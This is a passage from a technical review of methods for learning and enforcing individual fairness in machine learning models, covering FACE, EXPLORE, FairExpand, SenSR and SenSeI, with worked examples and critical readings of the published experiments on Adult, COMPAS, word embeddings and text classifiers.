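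In a further test, the team replaced the human ratings with COMPAS's own scores. Plain distance got 40% of the comparisons wrong and the learned metric 38%. The error rate fell most, from 35% to 30%, on comparisons with a wider gap in scores. The paper calls this a large margin, but the results varied by 3 to 6 points between splits.

A more basic problem is that the participants judged risk, not similarity or fairness. They earned a bonus of 10 cents for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did. A metric learned from their answers therefore treats two defendants as alike if people think they are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their reasons for thinking so.

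### FACE: removing what varies among comparable people

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, started from the premise that people agree about many cases even when they disagree about others. Both of their methods learn the matrix Σ of a Mahalanobis-type metric without the square root. The metric is computed on an embedding φ, the list of numbers a trained model uses to represent a person, a word or a text.

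FACE (factor analysis of comparable embeddings) needs groups of comparable inputs, which may differ in sensitive attributes but are alike in everything relevant. It assumes that each embedding is a sum of three parts:

φ = *Au* + *Bv* + noise,

where *u* stands for the sensitive attributes, *v* for the relevant ones, and the matrices *A* and *B* translate them into the embedding. Within a comparable group, *v* is nearly constant. Subtracting the group's average from each member therefore removes almost all of *Bv* and leaves *A*(*u* − *ū*) plus noise, where *ū* is the group's average of *u*. The directions in which the remainders vary most must then be the sensitive ones. FACE finds the top *k* of these directions, with *k* chosen by the designer, and ignores all differences along them. If the columns of *Q* are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the learned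 matrix is Σ = *I* − *QQ*ᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix.

As a toy example, suppose that an embedding turns each CV into a point in the plane, and a recruiter supplies three pairs of comparable CVs:

| Pair | CVs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) and (3, 3) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) and (8, 3) | (4, 2) |
| 3 | (5, 5) and (4.5, 6) | (−0.5, 1) |

With pairs, taking differences does the same job as subtracting averages. The squared lengths of the differences are 5, 20 and 1.25. The differences in pairs 1 and 2 both point along (2, 1), and the one in pair 3 is at right angles to them. So 25 of the total variation of 26.25 is along (2, 1), and with *k* = 1 FACE takes this as the sensitive direction. Removing it gives

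*d* = (Δ₁ − 2Δ₂)² / 5,

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in the two coordinates. The CVs in pairs 1 and 2 are now at distance 0, and those in pair 3 remain 1.25 apart.

The CVs (1, 2) and (9, 6) are also at distance 0, although the recruiter never compared them and they are far apart in the plane. If a relevant skill also varies along (2, 1), the metric doesn't measure it. FACE can also pick the wrong direction. If the CVs in pair 3 had differed by (−3, 6), the variation at right angles to (2, 1) would have been 45, and FACE would have discarded that direction and kept the sensitive one.

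The statistical guarantee reflects this danger. With high probability, the error in Σ is at most the sum of two terms. One comes from having a finite sample and shrinks like 1/√*n* as the number of pairs *n* grows. The other does not shrink:

*b* = 1 / (*s* − 1),

where *s* is the weakest sensitive variation divided by the strongest variation from everything else, including noise. If *s* is 20, *b* is about 0.05. If *s* is 2, *b* is 1, which tells us nothing, because two such matrices that each remove *k* directions can never differ by more than 1. Collecting more pairs doesn't help if the people in them aren't really comparable.

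### EXPLORE: a model of yes/no answers

EXPLORE (embedded xenial pairs logistic regression) uses pairs that someone has labelled as comparable or not. It assumes that the chance of the answer "comparable" falls with distance:

P(comparable) = 2 / (1 + *e*^*d*), with *d* = (φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ Σ (φ₁ − φ₂).

At distance 0 the chance is 1, at distance 1 it is 54%, and at distance 3 it is 9%. This is ordinary logistic regression apart from the factor of 2, which ensures that identical inputs count as comparable. EXPLORE looks for the Σ that makes the observed answers most probable:

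1. Start with some Σ and compute the distances for a small batch of pairs.
2. Adjust Σ so that comparable pairs move closer together and the others move apart.
3. Replace Σ with the nearest matrix that gives no negative distances, and repeat with the next batch.

The log-likelihood is concave in Σ, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. If people answer according to this model, the error in Σ shrinks like 1/√*n*, with no term like *b* that remains as *n* grows. The estimate then converges to the metric behind people's answers, though that metric may itself be biased.

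Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when reliable groups are available, because a large group contains more information than separate pairs. EXPLORE is the safer choice when the labels are noisy.

### Tests on word embeddings and incomes

Word embeddings pick up associations from the text they are trained on, so European-American names may be closer to pleasant words than African-American names are. Mukherjee and colleagues checked whether such associations persisted under their metrics. For FACE, they treated 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as one comparable group. For EXPLORE, they labeled 50,000 pairs of names as comparable and 50,000 pairs of one positive and one negative word as not comparable.

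They then ran ten standard association tests. Three involved harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, which persisted under both metrics. The other seven involved race, gender or age. EXPLORE, and FACE with 50 directions removed, each made five of the seven statistically insignificant, while two earlier debiasing methods left all seven significant. Neither metric removed the association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female terms, perhaps because first names don't capture everything about gender.

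An association can remain even when the test for it is not significant. In one test with racial names, FACE greatly reduced the effect size, from 1.36 to 0.33. But for science and gender, EXPLORE reduced it from 1.05 to 0.65, and the result just missed significance (*p* = 0.06).

The team also used EXPLORE on *Adult*, together with a training method called sensitive subspace robustness (SenSR). They labelled two people as comparable if they were in the same income bracket but of opposite gender, and not comparable if they were in different brackets. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for high and low earners, was 79.4%, compared with 82.9% for ordinary training. Predictions stayed the same in 98.7% of cases when only a person's recorded gender or race was changed, up from 86.5%. Most of this improvement came from SenSR, which reached 98.4% with a metric its designers had built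 by hand.

The result provides little evidence about whether EXPLORE can learn what is fair. The researchers also removed a gender direction from the learned matrix by hand, and they based their labels on incomes rather than on people's judgements. If a woman earned $48,000 for the same work that earned a man $52,000, the labels marked the two as not comparable.

### Spreading a few known similarities

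Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, learn a new representation of the data from a fairness graph, in which a link between two people means that a model should treat them alike. The links may come from yes/no judgements about some of the pairs. But people find it hard to compare individuals from very different groups, so judges can instead rank people within each group, and the method links people in the same quantile across groups, such as the top tenth of each. Ranking is much easier than judging every pair across groups, but it relies on the "we're all equal" assumption.

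Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, asked how far a very small number of links could go. Their method is for data that already forms a network, such as papers that cite each other. It alternates between two phases:

1. Train a graph neural network, a model that uses the features of each item and its neighbours, to classify the items. The training loss includes a penalty of *S*ij × ‖*y*i − *y*j‖² for each pair, where *S*ij is the known similarity and *y*i and *y*j are the outputs.
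2. Train another model to guess which further pairs are similar, add ten new pairs to the known ones, and return to phase 1.

Eight of the ten pairs are the most likely guesses and two are random. Without the random pairs, the guesses almost always involved items that already had a known link, so the rest of the network was ignored.

Salganik and colleagues tested FairExpand on six networks, starting with 20 to 50 known pairs and running 15 rounds. They measured unfairness as the total penalty over the test items. On Coauthor, a citation network of 18,333 items, FairExpand reduced unfairness by 91% compared with ordinary training, but it also lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.92 to 0.78. InFoRM, an existing method that used only the known pairs, reduced unfairness by 75% with an F1 score of 0.88. On Citeseer, a smaller citation network, FairExpand reduced unfairness by 31%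 with no loss of accuracy, and InFoRM didn't reduce it at all.

The paper's balance score gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and fairness a weight of 0.3. The paper reports that FairExpand scored highest on five of the six networks, but its own averages do not support this. On Amazon, a network of purchases, the formula gives about 0.90 for InFoRM (the paper reports 0.69) and 0.88 for FairExpand. When the other scores are recalculated in the same way, InFoRM is also ahead on Coauthor and Cora, and FairExpand comes first only on Pubmed and Citeseer.

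Like Zemel and colleagues' consistency score, the fairness measure has the weakness of rewarding any method that makes all outputs more alike. The fairness-graph method of Lahoti and colleagues reached a perfect 0.00 on Cora, but its F1 score was 0.37, compared with 0.86 for ordinary training. Random links may help FairExpand partly in the same way, since they pull together items that nobody considers similar. The "true" similarities were calculated from the items' features, so the experiments tested whether the method can extend a known formula, not whether 50 human judgements are enough.

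### Assumptions, labelling and inherited bias

| Method | Labelling | Main assumption | Bias it can inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | About 10,000 comparisons per representative for 1,000 people | Consistent answers | The arbiter's |
| Pairs to treat alike | 50 pairs per participant in the study | None about the form of the metric | The participants' |
| Complaints | Every pair in every round | Mahalanobis metric, in the 2018 version | Whatever the regulator overlooks |
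| Risk ratings | 200 ratings from each of 20 people | Equal ratings mean similar people | Beliefs about who is dangerous |
| FACE | One group of 1,200 names in the word test | Comparable inputs differ mainly in sensitive ways | Any bias that the chosen groups don't reveal |
| EXPLORE | 100,000 pairs in the word test | Answers follow the logistic model | Bias in the labels |
| Fairness graph | Some pairs, or a ranking within each group | With rankings, equal rank means equal merit | Bias in the judgements or rankings |
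| FairExpand | 20 to 50 pairs | Known links help to predict others | Errors in the known pairs, which then spread |

The counts for FACE and EXPLORE are high because the researchers declared all names comparable and let a program generate the pairs, so nobody had to judge the names or word pairs individually. This takes little work when such a rule is uncontroversial, as it is for names in a system that screens CVs. No such rule exists for Nina and Oscar, who differ in test scores, schools and working hours, so somebody would have to judge many pairs like theirs one at a time.

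Human judgements can at least be checked for bias. Ilvento suggests asking the arbiter whether a trait such as race should affect a particular comparison. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters judge the same comparison with the trait hidden or changed, and a different result suggests that the trait influenced the original judgement. Ilvento acknowledges that this is not a complete solution. Information about race or gender usually remains in the rest of the file, and some comparisons can't be judged fairly without that information.

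## Sensitive subspace robustness

The fairness linear program takes a metric and assigns probabilities to a fixed list of people, but lenders and employers usually want a model that can also score people who aren't on the list. *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) introduced sensitive subspace robustness (SenSR), a method for training such a model, for example a neural network, to perform about equally well on comparable inputs.

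The idea for sensitive subspace robustness came from correspondence studies, which social scientists use to detect discrimination. A famous example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study of racial discrimination in the American labour market. An auditor can test a CV-screening model similarly by replacing the names on white applicants' CVs with names more common among Black Americans. If the model performs worse on the edited CVs, it probably treats Black applicants unfairly.

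SenSR searches algorithmically for the most damaging edits, so nobody has to think of them in advance. It then trains the model on the edited inputs instead of the originals.

### The metric and the sensitive directions

An edited CV must stay comparable to the original, and the metric determines what counts as comparable. SenSR uses a Mahalanobis distance:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = √((*x* − *x′*)ᵀ Σ (*x* − *x′*)).

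(The definition printed in the paper has a square on the left and a square root on the right. This is a slip, since the paper's later formulas agree with the version above.)

The designer chooses sensitive directions in feature space, which span the sensitive subspace. As in FACE, Σ removes any component along these directions, so differences along them don't affect the distance.

Yurochkin and colleagues describe two ways to find these directions. If the data records the sensitive attribute for at least some people, the designer can fit a logistic regression that predicts the attribute from the other features and use its coefficients as a direction. For example, a regression that predicts gender from CVs might give weight to attending a women's college and taking a career break, and the sensitive direction would then include both. The designer needs the attribute only for this step, not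 to train or use the classifier. If nobody recorded the attribute, the designer can use groups of comparable inputs instead, an approach that later became FACE.

### The auditor's problem

The auditor has a dataset of *n* people, each with features *x* and a true label *y*, and may change the features but not the labels. Moving a person from *x* to *x′* costs *d*(*x*, *x′*)². The Earthmover distance here uses this squared distance as its cost. The auditor looks for the edited dataset on which the model has the highest average loss, subject to

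Earthmover distance from the original ≤ ε.

Yurochkin and colleagues call ε a moving budget. If names differ only along sensitive directions, the auditor can change every name in the pile of CVs without using any of the budget. The budget allows small changes to relevant features, but prevents the auditor from turning a strong CV into a weak one and blaming the model for the lower score. A model is (ε, δ)-distributionally robustly fair if the highest average loss the auditor can reach within the budget is at most δ.

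There are infinitely many edited datasets within the budget, but duality reduces the problem to a search over a single number, λ:

1. Take any edited dataset within the budget and any λ ≥ 0. Its average loss is at most its average loss plus λ(ε − average cost), because the bracket is not negative.
2. Rearranged, this upper limit is λε plus the average over all people of ℓ(*x′*, *y*) − λ*d*(*x*, *x′*)², where ℓ is the loss.
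3. Replacing each person's term by its largest possible value can only raise the total. So for every λ, the worst-case loss is at most

λε + average of max over *x′* of [ℓ(*x′*, *y*) − λ*d*(*x*, *x′*)²].

The λ that minimizes this expression gives the best limit. Yurochkin and colleagues cite a theorem by Blanchet and Murthy, according to which the minimum equals the worst-case loss. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) pointed out that this theorem assumes only identical inputs are at distance 0. A fair metric violates this assumption by design, so they proved a version of the theorem that allows different people to be at distance 0.

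As a toy example, suppose that a CV-screening model has an average loss of 0.30, and that changing the names raises it to 0.45 at no cost. Suppose also that each CV's loss rises by 2 for every unit that the auditor moves it in the relevant directions. Moving a CV by *t* then gains 2*t* and costs λ*t*², so the best move is *t* = 1/λ, with a net gain of 1/λ. With a budget of 0.01, the dual expression is

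0.01λ + 0.45 + 1/λ.

It equals 0.70 at λ = 5 and λ = 20. The minimum is 0.65, at λ = 10, where each CV moves by 0.1 and the average cost is exactly the budget of 0.01. Of the total increase of 0.35, the change of names accounts for 0.15 and would remain even if the budget were zero. The other 0.20 comes only from the model's sensitivity to small changes in qualifications.

### The unfair map

For a given λ, the solution sends each person's *x* to the *x′* that maximises ℓ(*x′*, *y*) − λ*d*(*x*, *x′*)². Yurochkin and colleagues call this the unfair map because it shows where the model fails on comparable inputs. The new points need not resemble anyone in the audit data, so the map can also reveal unfair treatment of people missing from the data.

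An example with artificial data illustrates the method. The majority group lies on the left and a small minority group on the right, and the sensitive direction is horizontal. Ordinary logistic regression draws a tilted boundary that fits the majority but misclassifies part of the minority. The unfair map moves minority points almost horizontally towards the majority, and the loss rises sharply. SenSR produces a boundary that treats both groups the same.

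### The training loop

Training looks for the model with the smallest worst-case loss, which makes SenSR a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of people.
2. For each person, search for the *x′* that the unfair map would give under the current model and the current λ.
3. Compare the average cost of these moves with the budget, and set λ to max{0, λ − α(ε − average cost)}, where α is a step size.
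4. Change the model's parameters to reduce its loss on the edited inputs, with the original labels.

Suppose the budget is 0.01, the average cost of the moves in a batch is 0.03, and α is 10. The update is −10 × (0.01 − 0.03) = 0.2, so λ rises by 0.2 and moves are penalized more heavily in the next round. If the average cost had been 0.005, λ would have fallen by 0.05. In general, λ rises when the average cost is above the budget and falls when it is below.

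The search in step 2 resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone looks for a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. SenSR, however, allows changes of any size along sensitive directions and only small ones elsewhere. The published code searches first within the sensitive subspace and then in all directions. Yurochkin and colleagues report that SenSR may fail to reduce unfairness if the steps in the first search are too small, and that the model may not learn its task if the steps in the second are too large. They chose these settings by hand and say that bad choices are easy to notice during training.

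### Linear models and neural networks

For a linear model with unbounded inputs, SenSR amounts to ignoring the sensitive directions. Let the score be *w*ᵀ*x*, let the label *y* be 1 or −1, and let the loss be ln(1 + *e*^(−*y w*ᵀ*x*)), as in logistic regression. If *q* is a sensitive direction, the distance between *x* and *x* + *sq* counts as 0, but their scores differ by *s* × *w*ᵀ*q*. Unless *w*ᵀ*q* is 0, the auditor can choose *s* to make the score as wrong as desired, so the worst-case loss is infinite. This leaves SenSR with only the models that give no weight to any sensitive direction, which depend on *x* only through Σ*x*. Deleting the sensitive directions from the data and then training normally leaves the same models to choose from.

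The budget still has an effect in the relevant directions, which Ehyaei and colleagues calculated for several losses. With the hinge loss, another common loss for linear classifiers, and a budget on the average distance instead of the average squared distance, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus the budget times a measure of the size of the remaining weights. They also covered sensitive attributes with a limited range, which includes those in every real dataset. In that case, the average of each person's highest loss over all values of the attribute replaces the ordinary loss in the formula. The penalty for using the attribute is then finite, and its weight need not be exactly zero.

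A neural network's output can change along a sensitive direction and then level off, for example falling from 0.8 to 0.6 and staying there. Its worst-case loss is then finite even when the inputs are unbounded, so the argument about linear models doesn't apply. A trained network may therefore keep some dependence on the sensitive directions.

However, this dependence would not reduce the worst-case loss if training solved the problem exactly. Replacing *x* with Σ*x* as the input to any network cannot increase that loss, because every output the auditor can reach after the replacement was reachable before with the same amount of its budget. If the auditor had no budget for relevant changes, deleting the sensitive directions and training normally would therefore solve the problem exactly. SenSR can differ from this simpler method because it allows such a budget and because its search for the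 worst edits is approximate. Yurochkin and colleagues tested the simpler method under the name Project.

### How the definition differs from the 2012 one

The Lipschitz condition compares two people's predictions. Distributionally robust fairness compares the prediction for each edited input with the original person's label, so it also requires accuracy. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but its logistic loss is always 0.69, so it fails distributionally robust fairness for any δ below 0.69.

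Conversely, a model can pass even though it treats comparable people differently. Suppose an applicant who will repay gets a score of 0.9 under one name and 0.6 under another. The auditor's maximum loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. A model that gives 0.6 under both names has the same maximum loss, but only the first model violates the Lipschitz condition.

Distributionally robust fairness also limits an average over the whole dataset, not the gap for each pair. Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 people, changing one person's name cuts the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.01, and nobody else's prediction changes. That person's loss rises by 4.5, but the average rises by only 0.0045. Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that their audit detects only aggregate violations. Using an average lets them solve the problem efficiently and prove that the result generalizes from a sample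 to the population.

A stricter budget could limit each person's move separately, so that the auditor can't use the whole budget on a few people. The worst-case loss is then the average of the highest loss within reach of each person. This formula appears in *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), but that paper uses the same kind of worst case to find the largest violation of group fairness among all datasets close to the observed one.

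Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon proved in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (September 2026) that the original Lipschitz condition is equivalent to a form of stability under edits to the input. Let a transformation *T* replace each input *x* with an input *T*(*x*) at a distance of at most ρ from *x*. A model *h* satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant *L* if and only if, for every ρ > 0, every such transformation and every *x*, the predictions *h*(*x*) and *h*(*T*(*x*)) differ by at most *L*ρ.

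The proof has two short parts:

- If the Lipschitz condition holds, the predictions for *x* and *T*(*x*) differ by at most *L* × *d*(*x*, *T*(*x*)), which is at most *L*ρ.
- If the stability condition holds, take any two people *x* and *x′* and let ρ be the distance between them. Consider the transformation that sends *x* to *x′* and leaves everybody else in place. It moves nobody further than ρ, so the predictions for *x* and *x′* differ by at most *L*ρ, which is *L* times their distance.

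The second part requires a positive ρ, and two different people can be at distance 0 under a fair metric. Stability then holds for this transformation with every positive ρ, however small, so the predictions for these two people must be equal.

With *L* = 1, for instance, a lender could check the condition by confirming that no edit that moves an applicant by at most 0.05 changes the score by more than 0.05, then repeating the check for all other distances. The equivalence supports the idea behind SenSR, that individual fairness is a kind of robustness to edits. But it holds because the stability condition covers each input separately and compares predictions with predictions. SenSR averages over people and compares predictions with labels, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model with a low worst-case loss satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Taturyan and colleagues developed a training method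 only for group fairness and left individual fairness to future work.

### Names and sentiment

In 2020, Yurochkin and colleagues published results from testing SenSR on two tasks. One was to classify words such as "smart" and "anxiety" as positive or negative, using a small neural network that received each word as an embedding of 300 numbers. Companies use similar classifiers to summarise reviews and news articles, which often contain people's names. A name should not affect the result, so the team set the distance between any two names to 0.

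They measured bias with 94 names, 49 typical of white Americans and 45 of Black Americans. The race gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores, in log-odds. The gender gap is the same measure for the 48 female and 46 male names. To check for bias beyond names, they also measured a cuisine gap, which compares the sentences "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food".

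The team ran SenSR with two sensitive subspaces. The first was spanned by the 50 directions in which the embeddings of about 11,000 popular New York City baby names varied most. Only 32 of those names were among the 94 test names. The second, the "expert" version, used the embeddings of the 94 test names themselves.

| Method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
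| Ordinary training | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Debiased word embeddings | 94% | 6.85 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
| Robust training with ordinary distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Project | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, expert names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

A race gap of 7.01 means that the odds of a "positive" verdict were typically about 1,100 times as high for a white name as for a Black one. SenSR with the baby names reduced that ratio to about 1.35. This is a large improvement for a loss of one percentage point in accuracy, though some inequality remains.

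The third row shows how much the metric matters. The method in that row also trains on worst-case edits but measures them with straight-line distance, and it left more than half of the race gap. Project removed most of the race gap without worst-case training, but SenSR reduced all three gaps much further.

The expert version did best on names, but its cuisine gap was 1.11, compared with 0.23 for the baby-name version. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness over-fitting and warn against relying on expert knowledge that is too specific. The expert version's low race and gender gaps are also weaker evidence than they look, because its designers had set it to ignore exactly the names in the test. The cuisine test avoids this problem, but it uses only one pair of sentences.

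### Income predictions on Adult

The other task was predicting income in *Adult*, using the 45,222 records without missing data. The sensitive subspace had three directions: recorded gender, recorded race, and the coefficients of a logistic regression that predicted gender from the remaining features.

To measure individual fairness, the team made copies of each person's record and checked whether the model classified them alike. For spouse consistency they made two copies, one listed as a husband and the other as a wife. For gender and race consistency they made four, one for each combination of two genders and two racial categories. They also reported a gender gap, which combines the differences between men and women in how often the model correctly identifies high earners and low earners.

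| Method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.179 |
| Project | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.068 |

These are averages over ten random splits of the data. SenSR had the highest spouse consistency and the smallest gender gap, but lost 4 points of balanced accuracy. Plain accuracy fell less, from 81.3% to 78.7%. Adversarial debiasing, a method for group fairness, more than halved the gender gap but treated copies of the same person less consistently than ordinary training did.

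Even with SenSR, replacing "husband" with "wife" changed the classification of 6.6% of people, or about 600 of the roughly 9,000 in each test set. Changing recorded gender and race changed it for 1.6%, or about 145 people. Project scores a perfect 1 on the gender and race measure because its input no longer contains either attribute.

Yurochkin and colleagues consider the spouse result more telling because the sensitive subspace did not directly include the husband and wife features. It probably included them indirectly, since a regression that predicts gender would surely give both features a large weight. But Project used the same subspace and hardly improved on ordinary training.

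They conclude that SenSR does much more than ignore the subspace, but the experiment doesn't show what else it does. The budget for relevant changes was only 0.001, which corresponds to a typical move of about 0.03. By comparison, replacing "husband" with "wife" changes two features by 1 each. SenSR's advantage over Project may therefore come from this small budget or from side effects of the approximate search, such as training on extreme edits. Varying the budget would help separate these explanations.

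### Later evaluations

The consistency measure is still used, and *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) applied a version of it to methods for group fairness. But results from different papers are hard to compare. In *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), a model trained in the ordinary way on the same census data kept the same prediction in 96.4% of cases when only gender changed. In the SenSR experiments, the figure was 86.5% when both gender and race varied, partly because the SenSR test required four copies of each person to agree instead of two.

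Zhang and Sun wanted to guarantee fairness for every possible input, not just on average. They started from a network that a verification program had proved fair, usually one that was not yet accurate. During training, they randomly altered the recorded sensitive attribute so that the updates didn't make the network depend on it. The resulting model never changed its prediction when gender changed, and its accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training. They did not test SenSR.

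This guarantee is stronger than SenSR's because it applies to everyone. Zhang and Sun note that another method's score of 99.72% still meant unfair treatment for 18 people in the test set. But the guarantee covers only the recorded attribute. Deleting the gender column before training would provide the same guarantee, and neither approach prevents a model from responding to "wife" or to a career break. SenSR's sensitive directions can include such proxies.

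Ehyaei and colleagues raise a related objection to tests that change only the attribute. In one of their examples, gender affects education, and both affect income. A man scores 1 on education and 1 on income. If he had been a woman with the same talents, he would have scored 0 on education and −2 on income. The test should compare him with this counterfactual woman, not with a woman who has his education and income.

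In a linear causal model like this one, the difference between a man and his counterfactual twin always points in the same direction, so a designer who knows that direction can add it to SenSR's sensitive subspace. Nonlinear models don't have a single such direction, and Ehyaei and colleagues derived an approximate worst-case loss for them. They tested their method on *Adult* and on the COMPAS data, fitting a linear causal model to each. They compared it with ordinary training and two other methods, but not with SenSR. Under their method, a smaller share of people were close to someone with a different decision, but predictions were slightly less accurate.

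*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, October 2026) contains the most direct re-evaluation of SenSR. Zhao and Ng reran SenSR on *Adult* with its default settings, alongside SenSeI, a later method that penalises differences between outputs directly. They compared each person's predicted probability with a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions, and counted a violation if the two differed by more than 0.005. SenSR had the highest balanced accuracy of the methods compared, 76.7%, but 50% of people in the test set had a violation. SenSeI reduced this to 19%, with a balanced accuracy of 71.0%. Zhao and Ng's own method had violations for about 18% of people and a balanced accuracy of about 73.6%.

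SenSR fails this test for half the population, but some of the violations may reflect real differences between people, because the test combines a strict tolerance with a loose definition of neighbours. The tolerance was only half a percentage point. Between 5% and 10% of all pairs counted as neighbours, so a typical person in the test set had hundreds of them, and the most distant had almost the same weight as the closest. Under ordinary training, the predictions for two neighbours differed by 0.26 on average.

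The comparison puts SenSR at a disadvantage in other ways. Zhao and Ng removed sensitive directions from the data before training any of the models, which left SenSR less to correct. They chose the strength of their own method to match SenSeI's violation rate, but ran SenSR at only one setting and on one split of the data. They also don't report the violation rate under ordinary training, so we can't tell from the 50% figure whether SenSR helped.

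Measures based on neighbours also have weaknesses. Zhao and Ng point out that opposite differences can cancel, so someone with a prediction of 0.5 and two neighbours at 0 and 1 is counted as having no violation. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) adds that small changes in people's features can replace some of their neighbours with others, and identifies this as the fundamental reason such audits are unstable.

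Still, Zhao and Ng's result is consistent with SenSR's objective. SenSR minimises a worst-case average loss, and a model's average loss can be low even when many people's predictions differ slightly from those of similar people.

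## Other ways to enforce the constraint

SenSR trains a model to be accurate on comparable inputs, and similar predictions are only a by-product. Sensitive set invariance (SenSeI), introduced in *SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020), also acts during training but penalises the differences between predictions directly. Other methods correct the scores of a trained model, and a recent one changes only the instructions to a language model.

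### Penalising differences during training

As in SenSR, an imaginary auditor looks for the model's worst behaviour on comparable inputs. The auditor pairs each person *X* with another input *X′*, real or invented, so that the model's outputs differ as much as possible. SenSeI's regulariser is the largest average difference the auditor can reach:

*R*(*h*) = max E[*D*(*h*(*X*), *h*(*X′*))] over all couplings with E[*d*(*X*, *X′*)] ≤ ε.

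Here *h* is the model, *D* measures the difference between two outputs, E is the average over the population, and ε is the auditor's budget. The coupling must include real people as *X* in their true proportions, but *X′* can be anything. Training then minimises

average loss + ρ × *R*(*h*),

where the designer chooses the weight ρ.

The duality argument used for SenSR also reduces this search over couplings to a search over one number, λ. *R*(*h*) is the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

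λε + average of max over *x′* of [*D*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*x′*)) − λ*d*(*x*, *x′*)].

The two are equal because the problem is linear in the coupling and leaving everybody in place uses none of the budget. The proof also assumes that the expression in brackets is continuous.

Each training round therefore resembles a round of SenSR, but the search maximises the difference between outputs instead of the loss, so it doesn't need labels. The update also differs, because it uses the loss on the original inputs.

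If the auditor can change only names, SenSR's worst-case loss is the same for model A, which scores good borrowers 0.9 under one name and 0.6 under another, and model B, which scores them 0.6 under both. If *D* is the absolute difference, SenSeI's regulariser is 0.3 for A and 0 for B. With half the borrowers under each name, A has the lower ordinary loss (0.31 against 0.51), so SenSeI's objective is lower for A when ρ is below about 0.68 and lower for B when ρ is above it.

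SenSeI still controls only an average, and a model that gives everyone the same output has *R*(*h*) = 0. But Yurochkin and Sun proved a guarantee for most people. If *R*(*h*) ≤ δ, then at most a share δ/τ of the population has an input within distance ε that changes their output by τ or more. Replacing each person's input with the one within ε that changes their output most stays within the budget, so the average change is at most δ. If more than a share δ/τ of people had changes of at least τ, the average would exceed δ. With δ = 0.02, up to 20% of people could still face a change of 0.1 or more.

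### Toxic comments, occupations and incomes

Yurochkin and Sun tested SenSeI on two text tasks, using the language model BERT to turn each text into numbers. The first task was to detect toxic comments. Ordinary classifiers learn to associate words such as "gay" with toxicity because abusive comments often contain them. They measured consistency as the share of comments whose classification stays the same when any of 50 identity words replaces the original one. Each training run used only 25 of the words.

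The other task was to predict a person's occupation, out of 28 options, from a short biography. A prediction counted as consistent if swapping gendered pronouns and names did not change it.

| Method | Toxicity: balanced accuracy | Toxicity: consistency | Occupation: balanced accuracy | Occupation: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7% | 0.621 | 84.2% | 0.942 |
| Counterfactual logit pairing | 79.5% | 0.763 | 84.1% | 0.974 |
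| SenSR | 79.4% | 0.729 | 84.2% | 0.976 |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 0.773 | 84.3% | 0.977 |

Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the difference between a text and a randomly altered copy, without searching for the worst alteration. SenSeI's consistency on toxicity was 0.01 higher, but this means little because each method's consistency varied by more than 0.04 between runs. Even with SenSeI, 23% of the comments changed class for at least one identity word. On occupations, the three fairness methods were nearly tied, and none reduced accuracy much.

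The toxicity test lacks an important comparison with Project, which deletes the sensitive directions before ordinary training. The auditor in that test had no budget for relevant changes, so a network whose input lacks the sensitive directions has *R*(*h*) = 0 from the start. This made Project the obvious baseline, but the paper reports it only for *Adult*.

On *Adult*, SenSeI's balanced accuracy was 76.8%, about 2 points below SenSR's. Compared with SenSR, it had slightly higher spouse consistency (0.945), lower gender and race consistency (0.963) and a smaller gender gap (0.043). SenSeI's practical advantage is probably the weight ρ, which lets a designer choose how much accuracy to give up.

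### Boosted trees and rankings

Banks and insurers often use gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. A tree's output jumps at thresholds and is flat in between, so SenSR and SenSeI have no useful gradient for finding the worst input.

Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, therefore let the auditor move people only to points that already occur in the training data. People keep their labels when they move, so the method also considers every record with the opposite label. Let *Π*ij be the weight that moves from person *j* to the features of person *i*. The worst case is then a linear program:

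- maximise Σ *Π*ij ℓ(*f*(*x*i), *y*j)
- subject to Σ *Π*ij *d*(*x*i, *x*j)² ≤ ε, with a total weight of 1/*n* leaving each person *j*.

The optimization program needs only the losses, which can be computed for any model. Its solution reweights the data for training the next tree. With 1,000 people, the program has a million variables, but its dual can again be solved by searching over one number.

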